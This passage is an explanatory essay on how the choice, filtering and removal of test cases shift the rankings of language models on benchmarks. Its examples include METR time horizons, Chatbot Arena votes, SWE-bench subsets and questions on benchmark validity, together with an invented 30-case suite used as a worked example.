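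About two thirds of the penalty therefore came from the particular answers used to select the cases, and the other third remained when the model gave new answers. Li ran each model only once on each form, so it is unclear how much of the two thirds came from luck and how much from the wording. Either way, rerunning a model on cases selected from its failures removes only part of the bias.

A model that had no vote on which tasks to keep can also score lower if its relatives voted. For each of seven lines of models, such as Qwen or Mistral, Li compared eight-model panels that included four models from the line with similar panels that included only one. On the tasks kept by the panels with four, models from the same line that had no vote scored 0.66 points lower relative to similar models from other lines. The effect was detectable for six of the seven lines and was at most one point. A larger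 panel may not remove it, because on random panels the penalty from a member's relatives did not shrink as the panel grew. On MMLU, that penalty ranged from 0.25 to 1.26 points.

### What filtering does to a ranking

Researchers had already seen filtering change the rankings of earlier, much smaller language models. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, used each of 18 models in turn to filter four sets of questions. Their method, AFLite, trains many simple classifiers on the filtering model's internal representation of the questions and removes the questions that enough of the classifiers get right. They then ranked all 18 models on the remaining questions.

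Filtering with a stronger model left questions that were harder for every model. On MNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering. After filtering with the strongest model, none scored above 45%, and guessing would score about 33%. The ranking also depended on which model did the filtering. When the filter used a model's own base model, that model almost always fell in the ranking, usually by several places, and never rose.

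Part of this reshuffling may be noise. Phang and colleagues point out that when every model scores close to chance, a few lucky guesses can move a model several places. The filters also kept a disproportionate number of questions on which human annotators had disagreed, so the new ranking depended on the most disputable answers.

The same study looked at questions that people had written to fool a particular model, which is closer to what a tester does by hand. In the second and third rounds of one such set, ANLI, the writers tried to fool RoBERTa-Large. Most models scored near chance on these questions, but RoBERTa-Large scored well below chance. Phang and colleagues draw no firm conclusion because there are so few sets of this kind.

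Li found a similar pattern in a widely used benchmark by comparing models' scores on all of MMLU with their scores on the MMLU questions that MMLU-Pro retained. Stored results were available for five of the eight models used to filter the questions. On the retained questions, these five scored an average of 1.68 points lower than expected, based on unrelated models with similar overall accuracy. Llama-2-13b scored 5.36 points below its expected score, while Yi-6B scored 1.06 points above.

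The ranking of the models changed too. Among those five models and 70 unrelated ones, 261 of 2,775 pairs changed order between the full set and the retained questions, compared with 16 to 39 pairs for random sets of questions with the same mix of subjects. But most of those changes involved weak models that were close to guessing on the retained questions. Among the 35 models that scored at least 30% on those questions, only 7 of 595 pairs changed order, no more than with random selection.

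Filtering most clearly hurt relatives of the models used to do it. Four of the eight models that filtered MMLU-Pro's questions were from the Llama-2 line. When Li added 79 models derived from the filtering models, 36 pairs of models changed order by more than chance could explain, and in all 36 the model that fell behind was a descendant of Llama-2-7b or Llama-2-13b. MMLU-Pro's questions were also reviewed after filtering, and Li could not separate the effects of the two steps. The models are also old, so the figures are better evidence of the bias's direction than of its size among current leading models.

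### Topics that suit one family of models

A tester's choice of questions can favour one model even if the tester has not run any models. In educational testing, a question shows *differential item functioning* when people of equal ability have different chances of answering it correctly. *Detecting differential item functioning across multiple groups using group pairwise penalty* (2025) gives the example of a mathematics question that is easier for a boy than for a girl with the same overall ability in mathematics. If some questions similarly suit one model more than another of equal ability, a tester who writes about a few familiar topics may, by chance, choose mostly those questions.

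*Diagnosing Model--Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) compares OpenBuddy and Smaug, two 70-billion-parameter models built on Llama 3. Their scores on the 5,761 questions of BIG-Bench Hard differ by only seven correct answers. One model does better on the 250 questions about the natural order of adjectives, and the other does better on the 250 questions about working out the order of three objects from clues. If a test suite contained only one of these kinds of question, the winner would depend on which kind it was.

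Lee, Cho and colleagues (2026) looked for questions that favour a whole family of models. According to Li, they compared descendants of Llama and Qwen that had matching total scores and found that in five of six benchmarks, more than a third of the questions worked very differently for the two families. Two features of a question predicted which family it favoured, and they used these features to sort questions they had set aside. The families nearly tied on BIG-Bench Hard and on MuSR, which consists of reasoning problems set in short stories, but choosing questions by these features could give either family a lead of 6 to 11 points.

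That experiment shows how much a deliberate choice of questions can matter. In *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, Zheng and Yang (2026) instead removed questions that seemed to favour any model family. Using stored results from thousands of models in five families, they estimated how much better or worse each family did on a question than its models' other answers predicted. They kept the half of the questions with the smallest differences between families, preserving the mix of subjects and difficulty. They split the models' owners into two halves, chose the questions using models from one half and ranked models from the other, so no model's results helped choose the questions used to rank it.

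Only 2.5% to 4.2% of all model pairs from different families changed places. The table covers the pairs from different families that had been within one point of each other.

| Benchmark | Pairs reversed by removing family-favouring questions | Pairs reversed by a random half |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 47.1% | 18.5% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 42.1% | 25.2% |
| MMLU | 40.7% | 16.3% |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues) | 30.9% | 11.4% |
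| WinoGrande (deciding what an ambiguous word refers to) | 33.8% | 34.7% |

On four of the five benchmarks, the order of two nearly equal models depended heavily on whether the questions favoured some model families. No family gained on every benchmark. Part of the effect was unrelated to family, because on the same four benchmarks, close pairs within one family also reversed about 10 percentage points more often than they would with a random half of the questions. Removing questions may also have removed real differences in ability that the adjustment missed, so the new order is not necessarily more accurate.

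A tester probably cannot avoid this problem by reading the questions carefully. Zheng and Yang had two language models label the content of 250 questions that favoured one model and 250 matched controls, without indicating which were which. No broad feature reliably distinguished the two groups. Lee and colleagues did find two predictive features, but they needed results from many models to find them.

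*RankLLM* (2026) has evidence that extreme cases are rare. In results from 30 models on 35,550 questions, a single family accounted for more than 90% of the failures on only 246 questions (0.69%), after weighting failures by model strength. This doesn't conflict with the other findings, because a question can favour one family without every other family passing it. Many slight advantages in the same direction can still decide a comparison between two nearly equal models.

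Writing test cases on familiar topics may favour the model the tester uses every day. A person who has used B for a year has probably learned which requests it handles well and how to phrase them, and may write test cases in the same style. Collecting B's failures as test cases puts it at a disadvantage. The two biases could partly cancel in one suite, but the tester could not tell by how much.

### Retiring and removing cases

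Testers often retire cases that have become too easy, and the effect depends on which model they use to judge that. In the invented suite, A and B pass the same nine of the ten easy cases. Retiring those nine leaves A ahead by 12 to 9, still a lead of three. If the tester also retires the seven medium cases that A passes, including one that B fails, the lead shrinks to two. Retiring everything A passes leaves only A's failures, which puts B ahead. If a tester does this every few months and uses a favourite model to decide what is too easy, that model will keep appearing to stall while its rivals catch up.

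A rule for choosing cases that treats some models alike can still change how others rank. When Liu and colleagues rescored the top thirty SWE-bench Verified entries using only the tasks that some but not all of the top twenty solved, three pairs of neighbouring entries swapped places. Removing tasks on which all twenty had the same result cannot change their order relative to each other, so each swap must have involved at least one entry from outside the top twenty.

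Removing broken cases fairly is harder, because people tend to look for faults in results that surprise them. Suppose two of the six cases that only A passes and two of the three that only B passes are faulty.

| Cases the tester checks | Faulty cases removed | A | B | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 21 | 18 | 3 |
| Those that only B passes | 2 | 21 | 16 | 5 |
| Those that only A passes | 2 | 19 | 18 | 1 |
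| Both groups | 4 | 19 | 16 | 3 |

A tester who expected model A to win may look for faults only in the cases A lost, while one who expected model B to win may check only the cases B lost. Even if both remove only faulty cases, one may find a lead of five cases and the other a lead of one.

Leaving faulty cases in can also favour one model. Liu and colleagues cite an audit by Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) that found quality problems in more than a quarter of tasks. Removing the faulty tasks changed rankings on SWE-bench Verified. *UTBoost* (2025) compares the leaderboard of SWE-bench Lite, a 300-task subset, before and after corrections. An IBM system in 30th place lost credit for four tasks, and the system just below it, which used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, lost none and overtook it. The leader lost credit for six tasks but stayed first.

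A program can choose which cases to check without regard to which model would benefit. *Fantastic Bugs* (2025) assumes that one underlying ability explains most results and flags questions whose results don't fit that assumption. Experts then check the flagged questions, and across nine benchmarks they found problems in up to 84% of them. A tester who dropped every flagged case without reading it would therefore lose some good ones. This might also make the suite agree more closely with the ranking it already gave, because cases where a generally weaker model beats a stronger one are the kind that get flagged.

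### When selection changes scores but not the order

Case selection reverses the ranking of two models only if it lowers the leader's score more than the other model's, by at least the size of the lead. In the worked example, choosing ten of the thirty cases from B's failures lowered B's score by 3.5 cases, or about 12 percentage points, and left A's unchanged. If B had really been 20 points better and the bias had stayed the same size, B would still have led by about 8 points on average.

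The ranking is also safe if selection lowers both models' scores by about the same amount. This can happen when they fail the same cases, when the tester used both equally to filter the cases, or when the tester filters with a third model that is no more closely related to one than to the other. Both scores may then fall a long way without providing new evidence about which model is better.

Li tested whether three published subsets of coding benchmarks changed the order of models, by comparing each with the larger set it came from.

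| Subset | Main basis of selection | Pairs compared | Pairs in opposite order | Random subsets of the same size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Lite (300 of 2,294 tasks) | A rule about the scope of a task | 276 | 4 | 1 to 9 |
| SWE-bench Verified (500 of 1,699) | Human review of validity | 276 | 2 | 0 to 6 |
| BigCodeBench-Hard (148 of 1,140) | Difficulty for a panel of models | 11,628 | 935 | 615 to 975 |

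None of the three changed the order of more pairs than random choice would, and Li could not establish any reversal. This is not very surprising for the two SWE-bench subsets, because their builders did not choose tasks based on which models had failed them. The 276 pairs also come from only 24 systems, probably the 24 entries on the full test set. Those entries' scores are so spread out that selection could reverse few pairs.

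BigCodeBench-Hard is stronger evidence against the worry, since its builders did use models' results to choose tasks. About 8% of model pairs (935) changed order, which is close to the top of the range for random subsets of 148 tasks but still inside it. The random subsets changed nearly as many pairs, so the small number of tasks is enough to explain most of the changes. A hand-written suite is even smaller, and when its author collects one model's failures, that model is usually one of those being compared.

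## When a few hard cases decide the ranking

The fifth premise is that A's lead does not depend on a few cases. In the invented 30-case suite, it depends on four, all versions of the same puzzle. To judge how much this weakens the argument for A, we need to know why A solved the puzzle and B did not, and we can't tell that from the totals.

### How many cases it takes to reverse a lead

Suppose only A passes *a* of the cases, only B passes *b*, and A is ahead by *a* − *b*. Dropping a case that only A passes lowers the lead by one. Dropping one that only B passes raises it by one, and dropping any other case leaves it unchanged. Since no single removal lowers the lead by more than one, a tie takes at least *a* − *b* removals. Dropping that many of the cases that only A passes does produce a tie, and dropping one more puts B ahead:

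removals for a tie = *a* − *b*

removals to reverse the order = *a* − *b* + 1

The second line requires *b* to be at least 1, because if B passes no case that A fails, removing cases can produce a tie but can't put B ahead.

In the example, *a* is 6 and *b* is 3. Dropping three of the cases that only A passes leaves both models with 18 passes out of 27, and dropping a fourth puts B ahead by 18 to 17. Dropping just the four variants of the puzzle would therefore reverse the ranking. Replacing a case has a larger effect than dropping one, because swapping a case that only A passes for one that only B passes changes the lead by two. B could have won if the tester had happened to write two of the cases differently.

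A larger suite does not necessarily make a lead harder to reverse. Adjacent entries in the top thirty on SWE-bench Verified typically differ by one task out of 500, so dropping two well-chosen tasks would usually reverse their order.

### The share of hard cases at which the lead changes hands

A passes five of the eight hard cases and B passes none, but on the other 22 cases B leads by 18 to 16. The winner therefore depends on how many hard cases the tester wrote. Let *s* be the share of hard cases, and suppose the easy and medium ones stay in the same proportion to each other. A's lead is 5/8 on the hard cases and −2/22 on the rest, so:

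A's lead = *s* × 5/8 − (1 − *s*) × 1/11

Setting this to zero gives *s* = 8/63, or about 13%.

| Share of hard cases | Expected result |
|---|---|
| 0% | B leads by 9.1 points |
| 10% | B leads by 1.9 points |
| 12.7% | Tie |
| 26.7% (the suite as written) | A leads by 10 points |
| 50% | A leads by 26.7 points |

A and B would have the same average score if the suite had 3.2 hard cases alongside its 22 easy and medium ones. With three hard cases, B would be slightly ahead on average, and with four, A would be. A tester who wrote eight hard cases, or 27% of the suite, probably didn't choose that number to match the share of hard problems in anyone's work.

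The break-even share is a rough estimate. B's lead on the easier cases comes from only four discordant cases, which it won 3 to 1. If the models are really equal on the easier cases, A leads however few hard cases the suite has. Four of A's five wins on the hard cases also came from variants of a single case. If those variants count as one case, its lead there falls from 62.5 to 40 points and the break-even share rises to 18.5%. The reduced suite has exactly that share, five hard cases in 27, so the models tie.

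### How METR turns results into hours

METR's *time horizon* is the best-documented measure in which a few hard tasks have a large effect. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* as the time people typically take on tasks that a model has a 50% chance of completing. It measures how difficult the tasks are, not how long the model works on them.

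The version that METR used in early 2026 has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Sixty-six take people up to about a minute. Another 157, from HCAST, cover most of the range from a minute to 16 hours. The last five, from RE-Bench, are machine-learning research problems that take about a working day. METR pays skilled people to do the tasks and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If a task has no successful time, METR generally uses an estimate.

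METR then fits a curve to each model's results. For a task that takes people time *t*, the curve predicts:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

Here *h* is the time horizon, the task length *t* at which the model has a 50% chance of success, and *β* is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If *β* is 1 and the horizon is four hours, the model should succeed on 80% of one-hour tasks and 20% of sixteen-hour tasks. METR gives less weight to each task in a large family of similar ones, so ten variants count about as much as three unrelated tasks.

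A model's horizon, unlike its pass rate, depends on which tasks it passed as well as how many. A model that fails a few very short tasks gets a shallower fitted curve, which can cross 50% at a longer task length. When METR changed all of Claude Opus 4.6's results on tasks under 15 minutes to successes, its horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its results had improved. A few failures on easy tasks can therefore distort a horizon, just as a few successes on hard tasks can, so the simple counting rule does not apply.

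Horizons and weighted pass rates still give the same order if every model has the same *β*, as in the one-parameter version of item response theory. METR found that this fixed-slope version best predicted results on unseen task families. *How to game the METR plot*, a blog post discussed below, similarly reconstructed the trend over time from overall accuracy alone.

The curve mainly adds a conversion into hours, which makes small differences look large. A commenter on the post pointed out that Claude Opus 4.5 passed about 75% of the tasks and GPT-5 about 70%, yet Opus 4.5 had roughly double GPT-5's horizon. The conversion is also uneven. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) refitted the results of 26 AI systems with a more flexible curve and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes were almost as hard for the systems as tasks taking 30 minutes. Going from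 a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

### Fourteen tasks and a year of debate

In 2025 the leading models' horizons were between one and four hours. *How to game the METR plot* objects that the suite then had only 14 tasks of that length, too few to support the conclusions people were drawing about how fast AI was improving and how good individual models were.

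The post's main example is Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had a horizon of 59 minutes when METR first published the measure. This is surprisingly low, because the model succeeded on about 60% of tasks taking one to two hours. But it failed every task taking two to four hours, which lowered the whole curve. There were only six of these tasks, most of them cybersecurity contests. The post suggests, as a guess, that Anthropic had been cautious about training its models for hacking. This shows how the topic of six tasks could affect a measure of general software ability.

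The post also notes that descriptions of the HCAST tasks are public, and that many tasks in this range test skills developers were already training for. A developer could unintentionally raise its model's horizon by training it on similar tasks.

With so few tasks, METR could estimate Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon only roughly, at 4 hours 49 minutes with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Results on individual tasks near a model's horizon help to explain this uncertainty. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks taking 90 minutes to 3 hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Its score in that range therefore depended heavily on which tasks METR had included.

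### The fall from 12 hours to 7

METR's results for Claude Opus 4.6 provide a more direct test, because METR dropped some tasks and fitted the curve again. METR keeps most of its tasks private so that developers cannot train on them, but 34 of the 228 are public, including all five from RE-Bench. Removing the public tasks changed most models' horizons by only 5% to 10%, but it reduced Claude Opus 4.6's by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes.

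METR traced the fall by comparing the model with its predecessor on the public tasks that the predecessor had not fully mastered. Besides one that neither model ever solved, there were five:

| Public task | Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded | Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: reinforcement learning for a small chat model | 0% | 100% |
| RE-Bench: Rust programming contests | 25% | 100% |
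| RE-Bench: small scaling law | 25% | 86% |
| RE-Bench: fixing an embedding | 50% | 100% |
| HCAST: symbolic regression, level 2 | 0% | 83% |

Four research tasks account for most of the change. METR thinks Claude Opus 4.6's scores on them are legitimate. Anthropic said it had not trained the model on any of the public tasks, and METR found no sign of memorization in simple checks. The model also did unusually well on other tasks that, like all the RE-Bench tasks, involve optimizing something. METR treats the episode as an illustration of how noisy a horizon is when it depends on so few tasks.

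Dropping the public tasks probably did not change which of the two models ranked higher. Claude Opus 4.5's horizon was about five hours, and if it moved no more than most, the newer model remained ahead. But the newer model's horizon went from more than twice as long as Opus 4.5's to less than 1.5 times as long. The longer horizon applies to people whose work resembles a suite that includes those optimization tasks, and the shorter one applies to everyone else.

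Besides the choice of tasks, the estimated task lengths are another source of error. METR estimates that 80% of human times are within a factor of three of a task's true length, and that 80% of the estimates made without a successful human attempt are within a factor of four. The lengths of the longest tasks are the least certain. A statistician who works with METR, commenting on *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, said that only about 5 of the 30 longest tasks had human times. Correcting for such errors might reduce the leading models' horizons by about 30%, though METR could not rule out any reduction from 0% to 60%.

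### METR's replies

METR accepts much of this criticism. Its first reply is that the published intervals already include the uncertainty about which tasks are in the suite. To compute them, it repeatedly draws task families at random from the suite, then tasks within those families, then attempts at those tasks, and refits the curve each time. The chart shows the intervals as error bars, which people ignored when they treated the central estimates as exact. A METR researcher who helped write the original paper said he did not know whether Claude Opus 4.5's true horizon was 3.5 hours or 6.5. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the interval for Claude Opus 4.6 as 5.3 to 66 hours, which includes the 7-hour figure.

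This is a good defence of METR's honesty, but not of using its results to rank closely matched models. METR's researcher sees no point in caring whether a model is slightly below the previous best or 10% or 20% above it. He adds that comparisons between models are somewhat more precise than the separate intervals suggest, since models tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks. But METR computes each model's interval independently, so readers can't get this extra precision from the chart. They would need a paired calculation, with both models refitted on the same random draws of tasks.

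METR's second reply is that the trend across models matters more than any single estimate and is steadier. The suite's task lengths span a factor of about 10,000, and models have moved through most of that range since 2019. An error of a factor of two in one model's horizon is small compared with that trend, which covers many doublings. An error that multiplies every model's horizon by the same amount, such as recording human completion times that are too long, doesn't change the rate of growth.

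Reanalyses mostly support this. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human times and included people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out. The doubling time of horizons never changed by more than 10%, but individual horizons rose by 28% to 47% when failed attempts were counted. Other analysts fitted different curves from METR's and still found exponential growth, which answers the suspicion raised in the blog post that the shape of the curve had produced the trend.

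Changing the tasks had a larger effect than changing the analysis. When METR (2026) moved to its enlarged suite in January, most new horizons were within the old intervals, but the doubling time since 2023 fell by a fifth, from 165 days to 131. However, METR also re-estimated fewer than half of the earlier models. A steady trend is also of little help to someone choosing between two models released in the same month, because it predicts roughly how capable the best models of that month should be but not which of the two is better.

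By May 2026 METR was warning that its current suite, which had no tasks longer than 30 hours, could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. In METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (20 November 2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues add that these capabilities are also becoming harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and that the exponential trend continued. In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) puts the horizon of recent models such as GPT-6 Astra at about a working week, with a doubling time of roughly 3.6 months.

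Adding longer tasks is the right remedy, since the old suite had almost no tasks left that could distinguish the top models. But it also makes horizons depend more on the tasks whose human times are hardest to measure. If the error in those times grows with task length, it would also distort the trend, because only the newest models succeed on the longest tasks.

### Two votes in Chatbot Arena

Rankings based on huge numbers of results can be fragile in the same way. Chatbot Arena is a website where visitors put a question to two unnamed models and vote for the better answer. It ranks models with the Bradley–Terry model, a 1952 formula that scores each language model so that the difference between two scores predicts how often one will beat the other. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) estimated how much each vote affected the gap between leading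 models, removed the most influential votes and recalculated the scores.

Removing two of 57,477 votes moved GPT-4-1106-preview into first place, ahead of GPT-4-0125-preview. The two votes were losses to models ranked 43rd and 45th. Such upsets affect a model's score more than other losses because the formula gives a strong model a very high chance of beating a weak one. GPT-5.1, acting as a judge, found both votes untypical of what users would prefer. The top two models are adjacent versions of the same product, so a tiny gap between them is not surprising.

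The MT-Bench ranking was much harder to change. MT-Bench has 80 carefully written questions, and changing its leader took 92 of 3,355 expert votes, or 2.7%. Huang and colleagues suggest that the expert voters and careful questions may explain this. MT-Bench also compared only six models, and the top two, GPT-4 and Claude-v1, came from different companies, so their abilities may have been further apart.

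### Worst-case removal and random resampling

Huang and colleagues searched for the votes whose removal would change the ranking most. METR's intervals instead come from random resampling, which shows how much a result varies when the cases are chosen at random. The two methods can give very different impressions of how secure the same lead is.

There are 27,405 ways to drop four cases from the invented suite. Only 15 of them put B ahead, and each of those drops four cases that only A passes. A tester who dropped four cases at random would reverse the order about once in 1,800 tries, but one who searched for four cases that reverse it would always find them.

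Dropping four cases at random is too weak a test of whether the ranking is due to luck, because most of the suite stays the same. The usual method, the bootstrap, draws 30 cases from the suite with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. A leads in 80% of these resamples, B leads in 12%, and the rest are ties. This method draws the four puzzle variants as separate cases. If the tester instead draws whole groups of related cases, as METR does with task families, B leads in 24% of resamples, because about a third of them leave out the puzzle.

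Random resampling estimates whether the models would rank in the same order on another suite of the same kind. It can use only the cases the tester wrote, so if they all suit one model's style, every resample will too. It also reuses the recorded results without checking them, so any error caused by a wrong answer key carries over into the resamples.

Worst-case removal finds the cases on which the order depends, but a small number of such cases does not prove that the lead is luck. Suppose two entries on SWE-bench Verified differ on 61 tasks, as neighbours near the top typically do. One entry must lead by 17 tasks for the difference to be significant under the exact paired test. Dropping 18 tasks that only the leader solved, less than 4% of the benchmark, would still reverse that lead. Many well-established results would also fail if the 4% of the evidence that most supports them were removed.

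The method is more useful for finding which results to read. It picks out the puzzle variants in the invented suite and the two odd votes in Chatbot Arena, so that someone can check whether those results should have so much influence on the ranking. METR's removal of its public tasks is a third kind of test. METR selected those tasks because they were public, regardless of their scores, so the result avoids the bias of searching for damaging cases. The removal was still informative because the public tasks happened to include the ones on which Claude Opus 4.6 had gained most.

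### When only the hard cases carry information

The best defence of a lead like A's is that only hard cases can separate strong models. Both models pass nine of the ten easy cases, and we learn little about a model from a case far below its ability. On this view, the lead could only have come from the hard cases, so its coming from them is not a reason to reject it.

This defence is right about where to look for a difference, and it is why METR had to add longer tasks. But if only the hard cases count, the tester has a sample of 8 cases instead of 30, or 5 if the four variants count as one, and the easy cases don't make the result more certain. The defence also doesn't fit the invented suite very well, because the easy and medium cases did separate the models four times, and B won three of those.

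The strength of this defence depends on whether A's five wins come from unrelated problems. If they do, they are real evidence that A is better at hard problems, though five wins to none falls just short of statistical significance (p = 0.06). That p-value is also slightly too low, because the tester noticed the hard group only after seeing that A had done well on it.

If A knew one trick, its four wins on the variants show little more than that it can solve that puzzle. The ability may be real, like Claude Opus 4.6's skill at optimization, and a user with many such puzzles should choose A. But as evidence of ability on hard problems in general, the variants together count as about one result.

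A fault in the answer key could distort the scores more. Suppose the tester misunderstood the puzzle, so that A's four passing answers were wrong. A's true total is then 17, and B's is 18 if its own answers were also wrong or 22 if they were right. The tester could find the correct totals by reading the eight answers, four from each model.

A fourth possibility is luck, which rerunning the models would reveal. If A solves each of those five hard cases only half the time and B never does, A would pass an average of 2.5 of them per rerun. Its average total would fall to 18.5, half a case ahead of B.

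New hard cases on unrelated subjects would test the more interesting claim, that A is better at hard problems. If A's true pass rate on such cases is five in eight and B's is zero, 12 new cases would show a significant difference about 88% of the time, and 15 would show one about 98% of the time. If the gap shrinks to a case or two on the new problems, A's original lead probably came more from the puzzle than from A's ability.

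## Whether the suite stands for a capability

The sixth premise is that models that do well on the 30 cases also tend to reason well in general. It can be false even if the other five are true, because A may be better only at puzzles like these.

*Validity* is the degree to which a score supports the claim someone bases on it. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) points out that a benchmark can give the same result every time while leaving out much of what it is supposed to measure, so a perfectly repeatable score can still lack validity.

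### A repeatable score for the wrong thing

Suppose each of the four puzzle variants ends in a long multiplication. B reasons through each puzzle correctly but gets the multiplication wrong, so the grader correctly fails it on all four in every run. The tester records four failures of reasoning, although those cases measured arithmetic.

Something similar seems to have happened with BBQ, a widely used test of social bias. In one question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to say who is strong. The right answer is "not answerable", because the passage doesn't include that information. A model that answers "John" may be relying on a stereotype, or it may just have overlooked the missing information. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared the rankings. The average correlation of the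 BBQ accuracy ranking with rankings from reasoning benchmarks was 0.15 higher than with rankings from other bias benchmarks (95% interval 0.07 to 0.23). Yet BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that companies report for a new model.

A tester can look for this kind of fault by comparing a suite with other tests. If the suite measures reasoning, it should rank models much as other reasoning benchmarks do (*convergent validity*) and less like benchmarks of other abilities (*discriminant validity*). Even established benchmarks do poorly on the second check. For each pair of benchmarks, Desai and colleagues predicted held-back results in two ways, using either one ability per model for both benchmarks or a separate ability for each benchmark. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, using separate abilities improved the predictions by 0.011 when one benchmark tested knowledge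 and the other reasoning, and by 0.016 when both tested reasoning. By this measure, reasoning benchmarks had no more in common with one another than with tests of knowledge.

Among benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, a shared scoring format predicted similar model rankings about twice as strongly as a shared subject did. Two suites that both use a model as judge may therefore rank models similarly because of the judge.

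The 53 models ranged from tiny to very large, and large models beat tiny ones at nearly everything, so all capability benchmarks rank them similarly. Desai and colleagues did not control for this general difference in strength. Their results show that a suite's agreement with other reasoning tests is weak evidence that it measures reasoning in particular, but not that reasoning and knowledge are the same thing.

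### What benchmark builders do about validity

In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed how researchers handle this problem. They started with 46,114 articles published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search narrowed these to 2,189, and a language model screened out off-topic articles, leaving 522. Twenty-nine experts then read these and kept 445 that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark.

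| Practice | Share of the 445 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Defines what the benchmark is meant to measure | 78.2% |
| Uses complete real-world tasks | under 10% |
| Picks at least some cases at random from a defined range of tasks | 17.1% |
| Picks cases only from data that were easy to get | 12.3% |
| Compares results using statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty | 16.0% |
| Gives evidence that the benchmark measures what it claims to | 53.4% |

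Even where there was a definition, it was contested in 47.8% of cases, as with "harmlessness". Using test cases because they are easily available can also limit what a score means in ways that are hard to notice. Bean and colleagues give the example of the AIME, which students sit without a calculator, so its problems use numbers that are easy to work with by hand. A model's score on it would not predict how well the model does with larger numbers.

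Bean and colleagues also examined GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems that its builders presented as a way to probe "informal reasoning ability". Solving the problems takes reading comprehension and arithmetic as well as logic. They judge it generally valid for measuring performance on school mathematics problems, but want more clarity when people use it to make claims about logical reasoning. A tester who concludes from 30 puzzles that model A reasons better goes beyond the results in the same way, usually without having written down what reasoning covers.

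The review counts what papers report, so a benchmark may still be valid even if its paper offers no evidence of validity. The coding also involved judgement. Most articles had one main reviewer, and when two reviewers coded the same 46 articles, they agreed only moderately (0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The review leaves out personal suites and benchmarks that companies release without a conference paper.

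### One order or several

"More capable" has a simple meaning if a model that is better at one task is better at all of them. To a large extent, models behave this way. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines scores from 39 benchmarks into a single capability number for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) explains the method, which applies the two-parameter formula from item response theory to whole benchmarks instead of single cases. On benchmarks with more than 25 scores, the method explained an average of 71% of the variation.

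Ho and colleagues say that one number cannot fully capture capability and that they used one for simplicity. Some of the prediction errors follow a pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified. On GeoBench, which involves images, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Gemini models did better.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* examined what differences in benchmark scores remain after accounting for general capability. A single component, to which every benchmark contributes positively, accounts for about half the variance in scores. A second component, which is much smaller and only borderline significant, separates models that are good at operating computers and doing office work from models that are good at vision and advanced mathematics. The five models highest on this second component were all Claude models, and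 the five lowest were all from OpenAI.

Epoch AI offers two explanations for the large first component. The "deep" explanation is that a single underlying ability drives success at seemingly unrelated tasks. The "contingent" one is that the abilities are separate but improve together because developers work on all of them. Almost any fair set of puzzles reveals something about A's performance elsewhere if the deep explanation is right, but if the contingent one is, A's success at puzzles predicts its success at finding flaws in legal arguments only to the extent that its developer worked on both. Benchmark scores look almost the same either way, though Epoch AI counts the second component as slight evidence for separate abilities. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) also leaves the number of dimensions open, because too few models have taken the same benchmarks.

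For two models with different strengths, there is no order until someone decides how much each kind of task matters. The only exception is when one model is at least as good at every kind. Suppose reasoning consists of three kinds of task, and the models' true pass rates are:

| | Logic puzzles | Flaws in arguments | Planning | Suite of 10, 10 and 10 cases | Suite of 20, 5 and 5 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
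| A | 80% | 50% | 60% | 63.3% | 71.7% |
| B | 60% | 70% | 65% | 65.0% | 62.5% |

Model B is slightly ahead on average in the first suite, and model A leads by nine points in the second. A tester who wrote twenty logic puzzles because they are quick to write and easy to grade has in effect decided that puzzles make up two thirds of reasoning. The final scores don't show this decision. *Examining the robustness of LLM evaluation to the distributional assumptions of benchmarks* (Ailem, Marazopoulou and colleagues, 2024) makes the same point about large benchmarks. A plain average treats the prompts as a random sample of real use, which they generally aren't, and the right mix depends on the use.

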